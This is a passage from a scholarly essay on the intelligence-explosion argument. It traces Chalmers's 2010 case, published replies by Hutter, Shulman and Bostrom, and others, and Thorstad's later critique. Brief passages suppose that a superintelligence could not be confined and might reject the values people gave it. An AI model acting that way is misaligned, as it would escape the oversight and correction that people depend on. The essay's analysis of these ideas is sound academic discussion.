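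Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expected gains to grow, if anything. He pointed out that Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. This comparison shows that a small difference in ability can make a large difference to what someone invents, but it does little to settle whether designers can keep producing better designers, which is what the thesis is about.

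This argument doesn't establish how long a generation takes. At two years each, 49 generations would take 98 years, which is longer than Chalmers's "within decades" suggests. He acknowledged that the timing depends on the further assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

Chalmers credited the idea of a speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose programs with human-level design ability take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. Once they run on the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... adds up to 4, so an infinite number of generations would fit into four years. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent, intelligence exceeds every finite level in the same period. Chalmers accepted that physics rules this out, but he thought machines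 could still go far beyond human speed and intelligence before reaching a physical limit.

Vinge had not distinguished the speed explosion from the intelligence explosion. Separating them shows that this example depends little on rising intelligence at first. After ten generations, about a day and a half before the four years are up, the machines are roughly 1,000 times as fast as the original designers but only 2.6 times as intelligent. Most of the change up to then is what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Chalmers stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence, which is close to Vinge's point about the dog's mind, but he didn't use Vinge's terms or example.

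The four-year sum also assumes that each doubling requires the same amount of work. On the Extropians list in November 1996, Yudkowsky used the sum to answer Hanson, who had suggested that the difficulty of getting smarter might grow so fast that even smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that ever faster hardware could overcome any such difficulty. But if each doubling takes twice as much work as the one before, designers who are twice as fast still need two years every time, and there is no speed explosion.

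Manufacturing is another problem. By the 49th generation, engineers would have to design and install new hardware in less than a millionth of a second. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops, and assigns the longest delays to production because companies have to build new factories. A software explosion could avoid those delays, but Chalmers's illustration relies on faster processors.

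### The argument without "intelligence"

Vinge assumed that intelligence is a single thing and that it can be compared between people and machines. A reader might dispute either assumption. Chalmers initially made both, then restated the argument without them.

Chalmers replaced intelligence with two capacities. The first, G, amplifies itself: systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more. The second, H, is something people care about, and high enough levels of G bring high levels of H. For example, G might be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can create a system with more G than they have, and each system uses its ability to create the next, then G will explode and H will rise with it.

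The proof compares ratios. Suppose people create a system with 1.1 times their programming ability. Since G amplifies itself, this system can create programmers at least 1.1 times as good as the best that people can create, so its successor can have at least 1.21 times human ability. After *n* generations, the systems can have at least 1.1ⁿ times human ability. The proof still relies on the proportionality thesis, but applies it to a capacity that someone might be able to measure.

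The restatement shows that an explosion in one ability need not improve every other ability. Better programming ability might bring better scientific ability but not wisdom or happiness. Chalmers suggested that a system might become better at creating happy systems without being happy itself. He summed up the requirements as self-amplification, correlation between capacities, and "manifestation," meaning that the systems use their capacities. A sceptic can therefore say which of the three is likely to fail. It is hard to challenge Vinge's broader claim of runaway progress in this way.

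### Dates, routes and inevitability

Chalmers kept Vinge's idea of runaway improvement in the form Good had given it, but he was much more cautious than Vinge about dates. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the probability of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought software was the main bottleneck, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive. He criticized an early forecast of Yudkowsky's for relying on those trends, and the same criticism applies to Vinge's 1993 forecast. Vinge had reached a similar view by 2003.

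Chalmers also gave less weight than Vinge to intelligence amplification. He considered drugs, surgery, genetic changes, brain implants and education as ways to enhance people, and counted sufficiently intelligent people with implants as AI+. But biological tissue is slow and the brain's structure may impose other limits, so he expected enhancement that preserves a biological core to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion.

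Chalmers nevertheless wanted AI based on humans to come first, if possible, because such systems would probably share basic human values. Vinge had been less sure that humans were the safer starting point. Chalmers would presumably reply that human faults are at least ones "that we understand well." This understanding is an advantage only if it helps people control a mind much more powerful than their own.

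Chalmers dealt with Vinge's claim that the period after the singularity is unknowable mostly by leaving it out of his definition of the singularity. Bostrom had argued against the claim in 1998, but Chalmers did not need to refute it to discuss an intelligence explosion. He admitted that AI++, his term for superintelligent AI, might be too foreign to describe in terms of goals and desires, but he adopted such a description as a working assumption. He then considered four futures for humans: extinction, isolation from the machines, living alongside them as inferiors, or becoming superintelligent themselves. He would have had no reason to list these if he had believed that people could know nothing about the period after the singularity.

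Chalmers disagreed with Vinge most clearly over inevitability. Vinge thought competition made the Singularity unavoidable, while Chalmers argued only that it would happen if there were no defeaters. He divided these into situational defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, and motivational ones, in which people or machines decide not to go further or prevent others from doing so. He considered motivational defeaters the most likely. An AI+ might refuse to create a successor because doing so would be against its own interests.

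In a discussion with Chalmers, cadets and staff at West Point agreed that the US government would not try to stop AI+, because a foreign power might then create it first. This is essentially Vinge's argument about competition, but Chalmers mentioned it in a footnote without naming him. Chalmers thought that prevention might not work indefinitely, and that a singularity might be inevitable if the first AI+ was strongly disposed to create greater ones. But he thought that if AI+ systems without that disposition came first, they might be able to stop it. Vinge had not considered that possibility in 1993.

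Both men doubted that confinement could hold a superintelligence.

### Values and personal identity

Chalmers also asked whether greater intelligence would bring better values, a question Vinge had barely raised. David Hume thought that reason does not determine what anyone should want, so a perfectly rational being could have any goals. Immanuel Kant thought that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right, and more intelligent beings are more rational, an intelligence explosion might bring what Chalmers called a "morality explosion." Machines might then reject the values that people gave them and adopt better ones.

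Chalmers leaned towards Hume's position, which is close to Bostrom's. On that view, people must get the machines' values right, because greater intelligence will not correct them. Chalmers warned that a machine could cause disaster without being hostile. If it valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human survival, people could not expect to survive in the long run. Vinge had feared extinction too, but he thought the new era would be too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil. He hoped that a suitable ethics might develop from a rule he attributed to Good, that people should treat their inferiors as they would want their superiors to treat them.

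The longest addition concerns uploading and whether a person could survive it. Suppose someone copies Dave's brain into a computer without damaging the brain. The biological Dave seems to be the original and the digital one a copy, so it is hard to see why destroying the brain would turn the copy into Dave. But suppose engineers replace 1% of his brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months. No single replacement seems to kill him, so the digital person at the end seems to be Dave. Chalmers was unsure about destructive uploading but fairly confident that people could survive the gradual kind. He said that the philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity had strongly influenced this discussion. In 1993, Vinge had asked the related question of whether a mind that grew for thousands of years would have any fellow-feeling with the person it had once been. Chalmers came closest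 to this question when he suggested that someone could survive even a complete change of cognitive design if it happened gradually. Chalmers (2014) republished the uploading material on its own in *Mind Uploading*, and the puzzles about Dave do not depend on whether an intelligence explosion ever happens.

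## Published responses to Chalmers and later criticism

In 2010 Chalmers gave a talk on the singularity at a consciousness conference in Tucson, Arizona. While there, he and Uziel Awret agreed that the subject would suit a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, with commentaries on Chalmers's article and a reply from him. Awret edited it and received enough commentaries to fill two issues, which appeared in 2012. Awret's *Introduction* (2012) lists 24 commentaries, but Chalmers counted 26, including papers by the philosophers Selmer Bringsjord and Eric Steinhart that are missing from Awret's list.

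By Chalmers's rough tally, four papers endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it outright. Only three of the papers that rejected it disputed his premises in detail. The tally is a poor guide to academic opinion because Awret invited some of the contributors and others volunteered.

Awret began by quoting Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, then credited Vinge with introducing the word "singularity" in 1983 and mentioned a 1932 story by John Campbell. Chalmers's article includes all three. Like Chalmers, Awret left out Good's condition about docility. He was probably repeating Chalmers's history, so his credit to Vinge is not independent evidence.

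The list of contributors is a better sign of Vinge's influence. Bostrom, Hanson and the Australian writer Damien Broderick had all taken part in the 1998 debate about Vinge's essay. Broderick's symposium paper was about the singularity in science fiction. Chalmers replied that very few of the stories Broderick discussed involve machines designing better machines. The closest was Campbell's, in which humans under alien attack design machines that design ever smarter ones until they can win the war. Chalmers found some of this in Vinge's fiction, though less than one might expect.

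### Whether anyone would notice

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University, began *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) with Vinge's 1993 prediction. He listed Vinge with Ulam, Good and Solomonoff as mathematicians who had thought about the singularity early on, whereas Chalmers had called Vinge a science fiction writer. Hutter also made several points that resemble Vinge's without crediting him. He mentioned the "awakening of the Internet" as one path to a singularity, and suspected that a singularity might already be unavoidable because technology and market forces are hard to resist. He also remarked that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, which is close to Vinge's point about the sped-up dog. Since Hutter cited Vinge's essay, Vinge is a likely source for at least some of these points.

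Hutter mainly asked who would observe an intelligence explosion. He imagined a society of minds living in a virtual world run by computers that keep getting faster. If the extra computing power speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. If it is used to add inhabitants, no individual becomes more intelligent, though the society as a whole might.

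People outside would see the inhabitants speed up. At first the outsiders could record events and replay them slowly, falling further behind, until events moved too fast for their equipment to record. Hutter added that perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise, so a very advanced society might look like noise too. He concluded that speed could explode without anyone, inside or outside, experiencing an explosion of intelligence.

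Hutter also asked whether intelligence has an upper limit. He and Shane Legg had defined it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and had given every possible agent a score between 0 and 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could fully run. Intelligence cannot explode on this scale, but the result depends on the scale chosen. Suppose a chess program's score *I* rises from 0.99 to 0.999. The gain looks tiny, but if intelligence is measured as 1/(1 − *I*), the score rises from 100 to 1,000, and it tends to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. Hutter thought the first scale more sensible for chess, but he allowed that in a society of nearly perfect agents a tiny advantage might still decide which of them survive.

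Chalmers was more confident that people would notice an intelligence explosion. If it spread outwards, outsiders would have at least a brief period of contact with it, "or alternatively, sudden death." Those inside it would probably have some unaccelerated process to compare themselves with, and better algorithms would change how they think as well as how fast. But he agreed that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and suggested separating faster hardware from better algorithms and stipulating which counts as intelligence.

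In 2010 Chalmers had stipulated that speed alone is not intelligence, so his reply was a real concession. In it, he imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thought it would be at least as far above humans as humans are above dogs. Vinge had used a dog to argue nearly the opposite, that no amount of speed turns a lesser mind into a greater one. The two views are compatible only if human minds, unlike dogs' minds, are already good enough to achieve almost anything with extra speed and numbers.

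### Whether evolution was lucky

Chalmers had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out a gap in this argument. Evolution might need so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces intelligence. Any intelligent beings that did evolve would still find that evolution had succeeded on their planet, so the fact that humans evolved may not show that intelligence is easy to produce.

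How serious the gap is depends on an unsettled question about probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails. Someone finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were randomly chosen from the people created. Everyone is in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence is evidence for tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. The two effects cancel, and the probability of heads is one half.

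If the self-indication assumption is right, the evolutionary argument is fairly safe, because there are far more observers in a universe where intelligence evolves easily. But the assumption is suspiciously powerful. Someone who accepts it should still believe that intelligence evolves easily even if the other evidence favours the opposite by a trillion trillion to one.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that would be valid under the self-sampling assumption alone. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately. Observers are bound to find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestors, but they need not find that anything like it evolved in octopuses. The octopus's abilities are therefore good evidence that the steps after the first nervous systems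 were not absurdly improbable. They don't show whether the evolution of the nervous system itself was that improbable, because the common ancestor already had one.

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. Simulating the nervous systems of all the animals of the past billion years in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10^16. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, and a century of progress at that rate would bring the supercomputer only to about the bottom of the range. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or twenty-five.

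Chalmers had little to add to Shulman and Bostrom's analysis and was fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption. He nevertheless gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role and based his first premise mainly on brain emulation. Shulman and Bostrom had improved the debate without mentioning Vinge, whose essay contained nothing useful on this question.

### Attacks on the premises

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that if each generation of machines improves on the last by less and less, intelligence approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument stipulated a minimum improvement at every step. He was right about the logic, but this leaves the disagreement over the proportionality thesis, that is, over whether machines can keep up that minimum. McDermott also doubted that any method of improving AI works without limit. Chalmers replied that he needed only a method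 that people could extend a little, enough to get from AI to AI+, and that more intelligent systems would presumably invent better methods.

Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that a machine equivalent to an ordinary computer cannot create one of a more powerful mathematical class, and concluded that AI could never lead to AI++. He confused a machine's class with its intelligence. As Chalmers pointed out, mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine in that class may be far more intelligent than Einstein.

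Hanson made the opposite complaint, that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be interesting. He argued that IQ scores were already rising and culture was developing, so people would eventually become vastly more intelligent without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that three IQ points a decade comes to 90 points in three centuries, enough for AI+ at best. Hanson had similarly concluded in 1998 that Vinge was predicting little more than big changes. Chalmers had a better answer than Vinge because he had specified the size of the change and roughly how long it would take.

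A teacher in an audience at Berkeley raised the most instructive objection. Suppose a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better teachers, and that brain capacity limits what teaching can do. A defender of Good has to explain why designing AI differs from teaching.

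Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, on which he thought the whole argument might depend. At least one seems to have come close to doing so. In his summary, Awret reports that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that greater intelligence may bring diminishing returns in the ability to design.

### How later scholars placed Vinge

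Vinge joined the academic discussion around this time, as a respondent to sceptics. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Bringsjord and Bringsjord argued that believers in the singularity rely on faith, without rational or empirical grounds. A version co-written with Paul Bello appeared in a 2012 collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*, with a comment by Vinge. The table of contents in *The Singularity Hypothesis* also lists his comments on Eric Horvitz's report about a panel on the long-term future of AI, and on Theodore Modis's "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen." In the same collection, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon cited Vinge but referred readers to Chalmers and Bostrom for the arguments.

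In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg called Vinge's 1993 essay "seminal" but complained that even it used "singularity" in several senses. He found nine senses in the literature, ranging from accelerating change to infinite progress, and traced the main groupings to Bostrom's 1998 comment. He also wrote that the 1993 essay coined the term, though Vinge had used it in print ten years earlier. Sandberg listed Vinge under "prediction horizon," the idea that nobody can see past the singularity, and Chalmers had associated him with the similar "event horizon" school. So scholars had come to identify Vinge with Unpredictability, although he had stopped defending its strong form in 1998.

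Sandberg's survey also contains useful mathematics. In one simple model, knowledge *X* grows at the rate *gX*^φ, where *g* is a constant and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about the value of φ. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is greater than 1, *X* reaches infinity in a finite time, although any real process would reach a limit first. If φ is 0.5, *X* eventually grows only as the square of time.

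### Thorstad's case against fast growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but he thinks it implausible that they would then improve themselves quickly for long enough to leave humans far behind. He takes Chalmers (2010) and Bostrom (2014) as the leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis, and names Vinge once, as a populariser alongside Kurzweil.

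His first reason is that the claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. The other four are reasons to expect growth to slow:

- **Ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s it yielded less than one.
- **Bottlenecks.** If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole can never run more than ten times as fast.
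- **Physical limits.** Chips overheat, factories cost billions, and transistors are approaching the size of atoms.
- **Intelligence lags behind hardware.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Thorstad also warns against extending past trends. A famous 1960 model of population growth implied an infinite number of people by 2026.

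Thorstad then turns to Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis, which consists largely of a comparison between Turing and an average person. He objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also objects that the comparison conflates intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Both objections are sound, and Chalmers's 2012 reply does not answer them. In a later discussion with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, published by Edge as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers said that all human minds so far occupy "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. That is a reason to think greater minds are possible, but it doesn't show that each one could design the next.

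In Bostrom's more explicit model, a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the design effort going into it divided by its "recalcitrance," the effort each further gain takes. Suppose effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential and φ is 1. Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which makes φ equal to 2 and sends intelligence to infinity after 18 months. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, φ is 0 and growth is linear.

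Bostrom based his assumption on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and supposed that engineers had achieved each doubling with roughly constant effort. Thorstad cites economists who found that by 2014 each doubling took about eighteen times as much research as in 1971. On that evidence, recalcitrance was rising, so Bostrom's main historical example counts against his assumption.

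Thorstad is less convincing on the gap between hardware and intelligence. He cites a study in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But a linear rise in those ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning, because every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten. This is Hutter's problem of scale again, and it makes "linear" progress hard to interpret.

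Thorstad also attacks a stronger claim than Chalmers needs. He calculates that a system whose intelligence doubled every two years would take twenty years to become a thousand times as intelligent, and considers exponential growth often too slow for an explosion. Chalmers's third premise allowed decades, so twenty years would satisfy it. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that such doubling could last that long, but they don't make the falsity of the hypothesis "uncontroversial," as he thinks it should be. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers judged a milder argument, that once AI does nearly all research, progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median answer was a 41–60% chance that the argument is broadly correct, the same as in 2016.

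By late 2026, Good's forecast of 2000 and Yudkowsky's of 2021 had failed, while Vinge's window had four years left. Good's loop cannot run until machines do much of the work of designing AI, so the share of AI research done by AI helps show whether self-improvement could have begun. But that share does not measure proportionality, which concerns how much better each new system is at designing the next. AI could do all of the work while each improvement became harder to find. Thorstad's bottleneck also applies. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster. To test the proportionality thesis, researchers would need to compare successive models' ability to design AI and see whether the gains continue without ever larger amounts of computing power and human help.
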